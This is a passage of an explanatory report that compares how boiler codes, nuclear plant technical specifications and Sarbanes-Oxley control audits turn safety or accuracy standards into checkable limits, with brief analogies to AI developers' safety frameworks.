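Applying the formula would not have revealed the crack at Brockton, because the calculation assumes an intact joint. The Grover boiler had a radius of 36 inches and plates three-eighths of an inch thick. With 55,000 psi steel and an assumed joint efficiency of 70%, the limit would be about 80 psi, but a hidden crack could have left the joint with a small fraction of its assumed strength. To address this danger, the code required butt joints on any shell more than 36 inches across. In a butt joint, the plates meet edge to edge and the builder rivets strips of steel over both sides of the seam. The Grover boiler, at 72 inches across, would have needed them. An inspector could enforce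 this rule by looking at the type of joint, without having to find a crack.

Some of the code's requirements were less exact. Finished steel had to be "free from injurious defects" and have "a workmanlike finish", and inspectors could disagree about both.

### The factor of safety

A factor of 5 means that the shell should burst only at five times its permitted pressure. The margin allows for bad steel, poor workmanship, corrosion and anything else the formula leaves out. The committee had already judged 5 to be adequate, so the inspector only had to divide by it. According to Farm Collector, a magazine for enthusiasts of old machinery, factors had once varied between manufacturers, models and years, which caused arguments.

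The factor could also reflect costs and politics. California's 1916 draft orders adopted the ASME code with a few changes for existing boilers. The table applies some of the orders' minimum factors to the example shell.

| Boiler | Minimum factor | Highest pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Existing, with butt joints, one year after the orders take effect | 4 | 183 psi |
| The same boiler after five years | 4.5 | 163 psi |
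| New, built to the code | 5 | 147 psi |
| Second-hand at a new site, not built to the code | 5.5 | 133 psi |
| Newly installed, without the ASME stamp | 6 | 122 psi |

The rules allowed existing boilers a lower factor of safety than new ones as a concession to owners who had bought them before the rules existed, even though an existing boiler was no stronger than a new one of the same dimensions. For old lap-joint boilers, the required factor rose with age.

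Later rules kept the method but allowed inspectors some discretion. *UFC 3-430-07* (2003), a set of criteria for American military facilities, quotes the original formula and requires inspectors to raise the factor of safety if a boiler's condition demands it. Inspectors may not go below the minimum. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Maximum allowable working pressure for steel boilers* (2012) still applies the formula to power boilers installed before July 1983. Its minimum factor is 4, or 8 for horizontal tubular boilers with continuous lap seams longer than 12 feet.

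### How a private code became law

ASME could not make anyone follow its code, so enforcement depended on states and cities. California's draft made the 1914 edition part of the state's orders and required annual inspections of most boilers. The owner had to post a certificate of the permitted pressure under glass in the boiler room. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to build to the code, since a boiler without the ASME stamp needed a special joint inspection and, as the table shows, was allowed about a sixth less working pressure.

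California proposed to exempt an insured boiler from the state's own annual inspection if its insurer inspected it under the state's rules, using inspectors who had passed the state's examination. The insurer would have to send in its annual reports within 21 days and report at once any boiler for which it refused or cancelled cover, so that an owner could not drop a strict insurer without the state knowing. An insurer that passed a dangerous boiler might have to pay for the damage, whereas auditors of the same period worked for the companies they checked and could lose a client by being strict.

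According to the catalogue entry for the New York State Industrial Commission's *Rules for the construction, installation, inspection and maintenance of steam boilers* (1917), the paragraphs that match ASME's rules for existing boilers took effect in July 1917, and the rest in January 1918.

Manufacturers who sold across state lines still had to meet different requirements in different states. C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, described a boiler with 22 stamps for the various standards. In 1919 Ohio's chief inspector, Carl Myers, and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. According to the National Board, Myers summed up its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

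In 1921, the National Board issued its first inspector's commission, a licence that other states could recognise. A commissioned inspector checked a boiler during construction and signed the manufacturer's data report. The boiler then received a National Board stamp beside the ASME one, and participating states agreed to accept the boiler without further requirements, as Engineered Systems' *Data Reports* explains. By 1924, 338 inspectors held commissions, 75 manufacturers could register boilers, and 20,000 boilers had the stamp.

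Most of this arrangement survives. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules*, the board may adopt the rules of a recognised engineering organisation, which gain the force of law once the state fire marshal files them. For heating boilers it has adopted the 2019 edition of the relevant ASME section, so ASME's later changes do not automatically become state law. Some states took much longer to pass boiler laws. South Carolina got one only in 2005, after 30 years and on the twentieth attempt, according to the National Board's *South Carolina's Boiler Law*.

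### Did the code make boilers safer?

ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding" but gives no supporting figures. The counts from the 1880s show how serious the problem was before the code. Measuring what the code achieved would also require comparable later figures and the number of boilers in use.

Even a steep fall in explosions would have several possible causes. Before 1900, steel had begun to replace wrought iron in boiler drums, and some builders were already using butt joints. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced welded drums, X-ray examination of welds and reliable controls that responded when a burner's flame went out. Factories replaced their own steam engines with electricity from central power stations, so fewer people worked beside a boiler. The code probably spread some of these improvements, so its effect is harder to separate from theirs.

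States adopted the code at different times, so a fairer test would compare explosions per boiler before and after adoption, using states that had not yet adopted it as the control. The stronger argument for the code is its engineering. It restricted a joint that could hide fatal cracks and required a stated margin between working pressure and bursting pressure.

### New designs and new editions

The code grew from 114 pages to more than 16,000 in the 2001 edition, in which 12 of the 28 books dealt with components for nuclear power plants. More than 800 volunteers revise the code, which ASME publishes in new editions. Anyone can send ASME an inquiry about unclear wording, and ASME publishes its written replies as interpretations. A 1943 edition of ASME's vessel code also let state authorities refer doubtful points to the committee, so that inspectors in different states could follow the same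 answer.

New designs are harder to handle because a builder may want to use a material or method that the code does not yet cover. ASME issues rulings, called code cases, that permit the new material or method and set rules for it. The inspector can then check the boiler against the ruling instead of judging an unfamiliar design alone.

Welding shows how much a new method can depend on a way to check it. A weld can hide flaws, as a lap joint can hide cracks, but an X-ray can reveal them. Iowa's rule for older power boilers limits those with fusion-welded seams to 15 psi unless the builder X-rayed the seams and heated them to relieve stress. If the builder did both and met the ASME code of the time, the ordinary formula sets the limit.

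## How does a nuclear plant's licence turn a safety analysis into limits?

The boiler code gave every inspector the same formula, but nuclear plants differ in design and site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore has each operator analyse its own plant, then attaches the resulting limits to that plant's licence. These limits, called technical specifications, include how much water may leak from the reactor's cooling system, how long a pump may be out of service and how often staff must test it. The operator, or licensee, must obey them and can't change them without the NRC's approval.

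### From "adequate protection" to a number

The broadest test comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. As the NRC explains in the Federal Register (1995), the Act makes technical specifications part of every operating licence. They must contain the information the NRC needs to find that the plant will provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The Act doesn't define that standard, and two engineers could easily disagree about whether a plant meets it.

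The applicant therefore writes a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and calculates what would happen in accidents and lesser disturbances, such as a broken pipe. Each calculation assumes starting conditions, such as the coolant pressure and the number of working pumps. The result holds only while the plant stays within those assumptions, so they become limits in the licence. According to NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text from 2013, if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications will impose the same limit.

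The NRC's staff check the report against their own acceptance criteria and write a separate evaluation. In a 1988 review, they explained that the radiation doses they accept for a plant may be "some small fraction" of those in the regulations, to allow for uncertainty in the analysis. This margin serves the same purpose as the boiler code's factor of safety. The applicant and the NRC argue about adequacy before the plant runs, and inspectors can then concentrate on adherence.

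### The categories of limit

Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36) governs technical specifications. The table summarises its main categories for reactors, based on the current text of *Technical specifications* in eCFR, the government's online edition.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Safety limits | Bounds on important variables that protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity |
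| Limiting safety system settings | The points at which automatic protection must act, early enough to keep the plant within a safety limit |
| Limiting conditions for operation | The lowest level of equipment or performance that safe operation requires |
| Surveillance requirements | Tests, calibrations and inspections that show the plant is meeting its limits |
| Design features | Materials and layouts that would significantly affect safety if someone altered them, and that no category above covers |
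| Administrative controls | Organisation, procedures, records, internal review and reporting |

If a plant exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must shut down the reactor and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. If the plant fails to meet a limiting condition for operation, the licensee must either shut down the reactor or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit until the plant meets the condition again. A pump can therefore break without putting the licensee in violation, provided staff repair it or shut down the reactor in time.

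The applicant must also submit a summary of the reasons for its specifications, other than those covering administrative controls. These reasons, known as the Bases, are not legally part of the specifications.

### The limit on coolant leakage

In a Westinghouse plant, pumps circulate water through the reactor under high pressure. A leak may be harmless, such as a drip from a pump seal, or it may be the first sign of a crack in a pipe. Specification 3.4.13 of NUREG-1431, the NRC's standard specifications for these plants, covers such leaks. The table gives its terms in the 2012 revision, though individual licences can differ.

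| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| When it applies | Power operation, startup, hot standby and hot shutdown |
| Permitted leakage | None through the pressure boundary<br>1 gallon per minute from unidentified sources<br>10 gallons per minute from identified sources<br>150 gallons per day through any one steam generator |
| Action if identified or unidentified leakage is too high | Reduce it to within the limit in 4 hours |
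| Action if that fails, if steam generator leakage is too high, or if any pressure boundary leakage exists | Reach hot standby within 6 hours and cold shutdown within 36 hours |
| Surveillance | Calculate a water balance and check steam generator leakage every 72 hours, or at an interval set under a separate programme. Neither check is due until 12 hours after the plant reaches steady operation |

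The Bases give a reason for each term. The limits apply while the coolant is hot and under pressure, because leaks are much less likely in a cold plant. No leakage is permitted through the pressure boundary, the metal wall of the reactor vessel, pipes and other components that contain the coolant, because such a leak means that the metal is deteriorating. The limit for leakage from a known source, such as a seal that drains into a tank, is ten times the limit for unidentified leakage, because the plant can easily replace the water and the leak doesn't hide others.

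The limit of 1 gallon per minute for unidentified leakage is set at roughly the smallest leak that the instruments around the reactor can detect in a reasonable time, so a smaller leak could still be dangerous. The steam generator limit is based on experience of how damaged tubes leak before they rupture.

Suppose that operators hold the plant steady for four hours and find that the cooling system has lost 480 gallons, or 2 gallons per minute. If the tanks that collect known leaks have gained 336 gallons, then 1.4 gallons per minute is identified and 0.6 is unidentified, and both figures are within the limits. If the tanks have gained only 168 gallons, unidentified leakage is 1.3 gallons per minute and staff have four hours to reduce it. They might tighten a valve or find where the extra water is coming from. Once they have located a leak and know that it isn't in the pressure boundary, it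 counts towards the higher limit for identified leakage.

An inspector can repeat the arithmetic, compare the results with the instrument readings and check the times in the log. Two inspectors with the same records should nearly always agree on whether the calculated rates were within the limits and whether staff acted in time.

They may disagree about which kind of leak it was. Water dripping from a gasket can count as identified leakage, while water from a crack in the pipe beside it requires a shutdown. Someone has to find the source to know which it is, and staff can't reach every part of the system while the reactor is running. A low total leak rate doesn't prove that the metal is sound. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate into the reactor vessel's head while measured leakage stayed below 1 gallon per minute.

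### What counts as operable

Many limiting conditions only require equipment to be "operable", without specifying a leakage rate or pressure. For example, a companion to the leakage limit requires operable leak detectors. NUREG-1431 defines equipment as operable if it can perform its specified safety function and the power, cooling, controls and other support it needs are also available.

Operability concerns what the equipment would do in an accident, which nobody can observe on an ordinary day, though a surveillance test provides evidence. Suppose that a pump delivered the required flow in a test on Tuesday, and on Thursday a technician notices oil leaking from one of its bearings. The pump still runs, but an accident might require it to run for days, so engineers have to estimate how fast it is losing oil and how long the bearing would last. The specifications set an exact deadline for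 repairing the pump, but it starts to run only if staff decide that the pump is inoperable.

In its training manual, the NRC tells students always to read the Bases before reaching a conclusion, since they may define operability more exactly for a given system. However, the licensee can revise the Bases without a licence amendment if the change passes a regulatory test. The company under inspection therefore has some control over the text that guides judgments about whether its systems are operable.

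Under some newer provisions, the inspector has to consider whether a risk assessment was sound as well as whether a test was done or a protective door was in place. If staff discover that they have missed a surveillance test, they can delay it without declaring the system inoperable, provided they evaluate and manage the risk. At plants that have adopted a further change, staff can, on similar terms, treat a safety system as operable for up to 30 days while a door or floor plug that protects it is missing.

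### From custom to standard specifications

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued 10 CFR 50.36 in December 1968. The rule set out the categories of technical specifications and required that they be derived from the safety analysis, but gave no clear test of what to include. If an older licence had no designated specifications, the rule treated the entire safety analysis report as its specifications.

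At first, each plant had its own specifications. According to the training manual, these varied greatly in technical content and in how licensees and NRC inspectors interpreted them. In the 1970s the NRC began issuing standard specifications for each reactor supplier's designs. New plants used them as a template, and many older plants converted to them.

The standard versions did not stop specifications from growing. The NRC wrote in the Federal Register that after 1969 specifications came to include almost every requirement for operating a reactor, partly because nobody had defined what belonged in them. Applications to amend licences increased several-fold. The NRC concluded that the longer specifications and additional applications distracted its staff and licensees from the most important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety".

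A member of the public found it curious that an industry and an agency that claimed to quantify the risks of nuclear power could not quantify this one, and suggested that it might not exist. The NRC agreed that it had limited ability to measure the effect but went ahead with shorter specifications. It relied on professional judgment and offered no comparison of plants with long and short specifications.

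In 1979 an NRC appeal board, in a case about the Trojan plant in Oregon, interpreted technical specifications as reserved for conditions needed to prevent an immediate threat to the public. The NRC took years to turn that idea into a rule for sorting requirements. In March 1982 it proposed dividing them into two groups. Licensees would need prior approval to change any requirement in the first group, but could make most changes to the second, the "supplemental specifications", without it. The NRC deferred the plan because it struggled to define criteria for the division and had more urgent licensing work.

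In 1985, studies by an NRC task group and an industry committee proposed criteria for deciding which limits had to stay in the technical specifications, and recommended completely rewriting the standard specifications. The NRC adopted a modified set of three criteria in an interim policy in February 1987. Groups of plant owners then applied them to the existing standard specifications, and the NRC's staff published a review of the results in 1988. Of the 165 limiting conditions in the Westinghouse version, 92 had to stay and 73 (44%) could move to documents that licensees controlled. For the other suppliers' designs, 35% to 45% could move.

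For Babcock & Wilcox plants, the requirements that could be moved out of the licence covered fire hose stations, weather instruments and crane travel over the spent fuel pool. The owners also thought the requirements for instruments used to shut down a reactor from outside the control room were unimportant enough to move, but the staff refused because fires could contribute significantly to the risk of a core melting.

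The NRC issued improved standard specifications in September 1992, after long discussions with owners and suppliers. The new layout put each condition beside the required action and the time allowed for it, so operators could find what to do. The NRC issued a final policy in 1993 and the rule in July 1995, more than 26 years after the original rule. Its *Technical Specifications* page describes sets of standard specifications for five types of operating reactor and for a newer Westinghouse design. The NRC keeps modifying them through generic changes that many plants can adopt.

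### The four criteria

Under the 1995 rule, a plant needs a limiting condition for anything that meets at least one of four criteria. In the table, a barrier is anything that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel, the coolant's pressure boundary or the containment building. The examples come from the NRC staff's 1988 review of Babcock & Wilcox plants, except the last, which comes from the NRC's final policy.

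| Criterion | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installed instruments that detect significant abnormal deterioration of the coolant's pressure boundary and show it in the control room | Leak detection system |
| 2 | A variable, design feature or operating restriction that an accident analysis takes as its starting point, where the accident threatens a barrier or assumes that it fails | Limit on coolant leakage |
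| 3 | Equipment on the main path to controlling such an accident | Emergency core cooling |
| 4 | Equipment that operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant to public health and safety | Residual heat removal |

The criteria needed interpretation. The 1988 review limited criterion 1 to instruments that detect actual leaks, excluding those that detect earlier warning signs, such as loose-parts monitors. It limited criterion 3 to the main equipment and its duplicates, excluding backup systems of a different kind. But the staff read criterion 2 broadly, to include starting conditions that operators can't see directly from the control room, if other specialists measure them periodically.

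Criterion 4 was the most disputed. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident, so it can reveal weaknesses that the standard accident analyses miss. An industry commenter wanted the NRC to delay the rule until both sides agreed on what the criterion meant. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had already asked for a fuller definition of "significant".

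The NRC replied that a requirement would qualify if it was necessary for adequate protection or provided substantial additional protection. It expected to refine the phrase with experience and saw no need to wait. The commenter also wanted to remove operating experience from the criterion as too subjective, but the NRC kept it because not every risk model captured everything learned from running plants. The NRC codified the criteria 13 years after the failed 1982 proposal, although one of them still depended on a word whose meaning was unsettled.

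### Who can change a limit

A licensee that wants to change a technical specification must apply for a licence amendment, and the NRC must approve it before the change takes effect, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework. The public can comment on a proposed amendment and request a hearing. For example, a monthly notice in the Federal Register (2026), covering amendments from 27 February to 26 March, set deadlines of 14 May for comments and 15 June for hearing requests.

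The NRC is also constrained when it wants to add a requirement to an existing plant. Under its backfit rule, it generally has to show that a substantial gain in safety justifies the cost, unless the requirement is necessary for adequate protection.

Limits that moved out of the specifications lost some of this protection. Marvin Lewis, a Philadelphia resident, complained to the NRC that licensees could change them without an amendment and without giving the public a chance to intervene. Grimes (1994), replying for the NRC, pointed to 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that determines which changes to a plant as described in its safety analysis report still need approval. But the Commission had acknowledged, in the policy statement Grimes enclosed, that some requirements would move to documents that were not directly enforceable, as technical specifications are. In 1995 it maintained that it could still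 carry out inspections and punish violations. Lewis was still right that a licensee could change some of the moved limits by itself.

### Deadlines based on risk

A standard completion time gives staff a fixed period to repair a piece of equipment. That period can be too short if everything else at the plant works, or too long if several other systems are also down. Under a risk-informed completion time, the licensee uses a probabilistic model of its own plant to calculate whether it can safely take longer.

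The industry guidance, NEI 06-09, allows the extra time to run until the added probability of core damage reaches one in 100,000. A similar limit applies to large early releases of radioactivity. For core damage, the calculation is

T = 10⁻⁵ / (F₁ − F₀)

where T is the time allowed in years, F₁ is the yearly frequency of core damage with the equipment out of service, and F₀ is the frequency with everything working. If a broken pump raises the frequency by 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, staff have 0.05 years, or about 18 days. If it raises the frequency by only 10⁻⁴, the formula gives about 36 days, but the NRC caps the period at 30.

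Under the NRC's manual, staff must also recalculate the time before any planned change to the plant's equipment. After an unplanned change, they must do this within 12 hours or the original fixed completion time, whichever is shorter. They can't use the method to deliberately disable a whole safety function. The manual recorded pilots but no adoptions in 2013, and the NRC has since approved such programmes at many plants.

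An inspector can check a fixed deadline with little more than two dates. To check a calculated deadline, the inspector also has to know whether staff entered the right equipment into the model and whether the model reflects the plant. The NRC approves the method in advance, so inspectors don't have to settle every modelling question, but a reviewer without the model could not confirm the result.

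### Changes under way in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. As of July 2026, the NRC had last amended 10 CFR 50.36 in December 2024, before the order. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, does not list that section among its main provisions, but it does list 10 CFR 50.59, which governs many of the limits that moved out of the specifications.

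A licensee currently needs approval for a change that would cause a "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of certain accidents or malfunctions. The NRC's proposal would let licensees use numerical risk results to show that a change stays below that threshold. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that they would also have to consider safety margins and whether enough independent layers of protection remain. These results could make "minimal" easier to apply consistently, but only if different analysts' models produce similar results.

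The proposal would also let licensees change some methods of safety analysis without prior review. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), they would first need an acceptable programme for testing their models and quantifying the uncertainty. The NRC would then review how a licensee establishes that its models are credible, instead of reviewing each model individually. The final rule is planned for 29 December 2026, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

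*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that a separate proposal in September would revise how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. Inspectors use such records to check what a plant did, so the effect on their work will depend on which records licensees can stop keeping.

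## How are a company's internal controls audited under Sarbanes-Oxley?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to judge whether a company's internal controls work. These controls are the company's own procedures for keeping its accounts right, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. Auditors rarely have a set figure to check them against, as a nuclear plant inspector does when comparing a leak rate with the figure in the licence. Each company designs its own controls, as AI developers do with their safety frameworks, so these audits resemble a review of a safety framework more closely than a boiler inspection does.

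An opinion on the controls is different from an opinion on the accounts. A company with bad controls can still publish correct accounts if nobody makes a serious mistake or commits fraud that year. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the current standard for these audits, auditors have to test a control directly and can't infer that it works from a lack of errors in the figures. The profession's 1948 standards already required auditors to study a client's controls, but only to decide how much other testing to do.

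### Who needs an auditor's opinion

Section 404(a) of the Act requires managers to state in the annual report whether the company's internal control over financial reporting was effective at the end of the year. Section 404(b) requires the firm that audits the accounts to give its own opinion on the same question.

The rule that put this into effect, the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), requires managers to state whether the controls are effective. They can't write only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a problem, which is the wording of limited assurance. They also can't call the controls effective if they have found even one material weakness, a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going undetected.

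Congress and the SEC have exempted many smaller and newer companies from section 404(b), though not from 404(a). According to the SEC, a company is exempt if outside investors hold less than $75 million of its shares, or if they hold less than $700 million and its annual revenue is under $100 million. Newly listed companies with revenue under $1.235 billion are exempt for about five years, or less if they grow too large to qualify.

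In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending the exemption to many more companies. The SEC estimates that 80.8% of companies filing on domestic forms would be exempt, according to the National Law Review, although they account for only 6.5% of the value of shares held by outside investors. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, calculates that about 1,600 companies would no longer need an auditor's opinion on their controls, or 58% of those that now get one. These companies include GE Vernova, which has about $38 billion in revenue but has reported to the SEC as a separate company for less than five years.

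### The COSO framework

The SEC first proposed to define internal control by reference to an auditing standard. Several commenters objected that this standard gave managers no way to tell whether their controls were effective. In the final rule, the SEC therefore told managers to use a "suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that had followed a fair procedure, including public comment. The framework must have every characteristic the IAASB requires of suitable criteria except understandability. The auditor must use the same framework as the managers.

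The SEC didn't require a particular framework, but it named one that qualified, the *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* published in 1992 by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO). The five accounting and finance bodies that formed COSO had sponsored the Treadway Commission, a private inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting, in 1985. The commission's 1987 report recommended that they reconcile the various definitions of internal control then in use, which led to the framework. It was ten years old when Congress made the audits compulsory in 2002.

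The 1992 framework divides internal control into five components. COSO kept these in its 2013 revision and set out 17 principles under them.

| Component | Principles | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | 1–5 | Integrity and ethical values, independent oversight by the board, clear lines of authority, competent staff, and holding people to account |
| Risk assessment | 6–9 | Clear objectives, the risks to them, the risk of fraud, and changes that could affect the controls |
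| Control activities | 10–12 | Controls that reduce the risks, controls over technology, and policies that put both into practice |
| Information and communication | 13–15 | Good information, and passing it on inside and outside the company |
| Monitoring | 16–17 | Checking that the controls work, and reporting faults to people who can fix them |

Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a company is committed to integrity, and the principles don't require particular controls, such as having two people approve each payment. But the auditor uses the principles only to judge whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the accounts follow GAAP. A failure of integrity or competence matters to the audit because it could let errors into the accounts, and GAAP already has criteria for what counts as an error.

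### Testing one control

A hypothetical company makes 4,000 payments to suppliers each year, totaling $400 million. Two managers must approve any payment over $10,000, and neither may be the person who entered the invoice. The auditor considers a misstatement of $5 million material.

The auditor first considers how the accounts could come to be misstated. *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), published by the Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, lists arithmetic errors, misapplied accounting rules and fraud as causes. For example, an employee might invent a supplier, pay it and record the payment as a purchase of inventory, so that the accounts include goods that don't exist.

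Next, the auditor tests the control's design (its adequacy, in the terms used earlier) by asking whether it would prevent or detect such a payment if competent people operated it as intended. The auditor usually does a walkthrough, following one payment from the invoice to the ledger with the same documents and software the staff use, and questioning them along the way. The auditor might learn that an employee can split a $30,000 invoice into four payments of $7,500, none of which needs a second approval. The control would then be badly designed even if every manager followed it.

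The auditor then tests whether the control operated as designed. Asking staff provides the weakest evidence and is never enough by itself. Watching them work is better, inspecting documents is better still, and repeating the check is usually best. For a sample of payments, the auditor could look for two approvals dated before the payment, confirm that both managers had the authority to give them, and compare the invoice with the order and delivery note again.

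The PCAOB sets no sample size for these tests, but auditors need more evidence where the risk is higher. Suppose 5% of all payments lack a second approval. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. If all 60 sampled payments have a second approval, the auditor can be roughly 95% confident that the true rate of missing approvals is below 5%. With a sample of 25 and the same result, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 11%.

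If two of the 60 payments lack a second approval, the best estimate of the failure rate is 3.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The auditor would want to know why the approvals are missing, because a habit of skipping the check at the end of each quarter is more worrying than one manager's week of sick leave. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite some failures, and there is no fixed limit on how many.

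The auditor's opinion covers the controls only as of the last day of the financial year. If the company replaces a faulty control in September and the new one runs long enough to test, the auditor can ignore the old one when forming the opinion on controls. A company could therefore have a serious weakness for eight months and still get a clean opinion.

### Grading a flaw

Auditors grade each flaw in a company's controls by how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. They don't need to find an actual misstatement to do this.

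| Grade | Meaning | Example | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control doesn't allow staff to prevent or detect misstatements in time | Two small payments lack a second approval, but a monthly check would catch any large error | Managers |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but deserves the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | One manager can approve payments alone at a subsidiary that pays out $4 million a year | Managers and the board's audit committee |
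| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement | One manager can approve payments alone across the company, and no later check would catch a $5 million error | The public, through the annual report |

An auditor who finds even one material weakness in a company's internal controls gives an adverse opinion on them. The auditor may still give a clean opinion on the accounts if other tests show that the figures are right.

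"Reasonable possibility" comes from an accounting rule on contingencies, which classes future events as remote, reasonably possible or probable. Auditors don't have to put a percentage on it, so they may disagree about borderline cases. The PCAOB also lists four indicators of a material weakness:

- fraud of any size by senior managers
- a restatement of earlier accounts to correct a material error
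- a material error that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed
- ineffective oversight by the audit committee

Auditors should find it easier to agree about the first two, which depend mostly on established facts, than about the fourth.

### Why the PCAOB replaced its first standard

The PCAOB issued its first standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2, in 2004. Ge and McVay (2005) quote its definition of a material weakness, which required only "more than a remote likelihood" that a material misstatement would go undetected. Under the contingencies rule, any likelihood above remote is at least reasonably possible, so the threshold was formally the same as today's. But some auditors and companies thought it included much less likely misstatements. This reading and the standard's detailed requirements led auditors to test many low-risk controls, and companies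 complained about the cost.

The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) replaced Auditing Standard No. 2 for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. The PCAOB has since renumbered it AS 2201. In June 2007 the SEC also issued guidance for managers, and its *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) confirmed that following the guidance was one way to meet their duty to evaluate controls.

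Under the new standard, auditors work from the top down. They identify the accounts where a material misstatement is reasonably possible, look at controls that cover the whole company, and then test detailed controls only where a risk remains. In the payments example, head office might review all supplier payments each month closely enough to catch any error approaching $5 million. If that review works, the auditor doesn't need to test the two-person approvals. Auditors can also use what they learned in earlier years, and they can use the work of the company's internal auditors if those auditors are competent and objective.

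This reduced unnecessary testing but left more to the auditor's judgment. Two auditors of the same company may now test different controls, and an auditor who misjudges where the risks are may not test the most important ones.

### How many weaknesses do the audits catch?

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated their accounts and had control weaknesses when they published the original, incorrect figures. Only 32.4% of the control reports that accompanied those figures disclosed a material weakness. In most of the other cases, the managers and auditors had reported that the controls were effective. The proportion that disclosed weaknesses fell over time.

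Incentives seem to be part of the explanation. Companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they were larger, needed outside capital or paid their auditors more for other services, and more likely to disclose one if they had recently changed their managers or auditor.

The 32.4% can't be read as the share of all weaknesses that the audits catch, because the sample omits many of the successes. If an auditor finds a weakness and the company repairs it before it causes an error, there is nothing to restate. Weaknesses are also easier to identify in hindsight, since a restatement is itself an indicator of one. But most investors in these companies got no warning from the control reports when one would have been especially useful.

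Other evidence suggests that the audits do improve reporting. In 2011 the SEC's staff found strong evidence that auditors' involvement made both control disclosures and financial reporting more reliable. In 2020 the SEC reported that, among companies with low revenue, those that needed an auditor's opinion on controls had fewer restatements than those that were exempt. The audits may not fully explain this difference, because the exempt companies were generally smaller or newer and might have made more errors anyway.

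These findings are compatible with Rice and Weber's, because the prospect of an audit can prompt a company to fix many weaknesses, and auditors can still miss most of those that later lead to a restatement.

Whether the benefits of section 404 justify its cost may depend on a company's size. Much of the cost is fixed, so it falls more heavily on small companies. The SEC cites a 2010 study by Peter Iliev, which suggested that the costs outweighed the benefits for small companies.

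### Checking the auditors' judgments

Some of COSO's principles are nearly as vague as a promise to test an AI model thoroughly. Auditors can still apply them, partly because all auditors grade flaws in controls on the same scale and with the same aim. The SEC also requires companies to keep evidence of how they designed and tested their controls, so a second reviewer can examine a judgment later.

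The PCAOB also inspects the largest audit firms every year and reviews parts of selected audits. Its most serious findings concern audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both.

PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, 55 of which included an audit of controls, and reports such findings in six of the 64. In two cases, as in each of the previous two years, the firm had not tested any control that addressed a particular significant risk. The number of audits in which it inadequately tested the controls it had chosen fell from six in 2023 to four in 2024 and two in 2025.

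Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that inspectors had serious findings in 26% of the audits they inspected at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, the 2025 rates were 34% and 33%. These rates don't describe audits in general, because inspectors choose most audits for their high risk and the mix changes from year to year.

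George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that the latest fall is entirely real. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer calculates that it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other possible explanations are better audits, a different selection of cases or more lenient oversight. Kramer suspects more lenient oversight, since the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four firms' reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. This could mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, although Kramer acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. The firms' clients could find out more by asking to see the draft reports.

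The Center for Audit Quality points out that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. This is limited reassurance about the other accounts, because inspectors often can't tell whether the figures are wrong. They see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to the company's books.

Auditors and managers also face penalties. The PCAOB took 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and the fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its annual report, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime.

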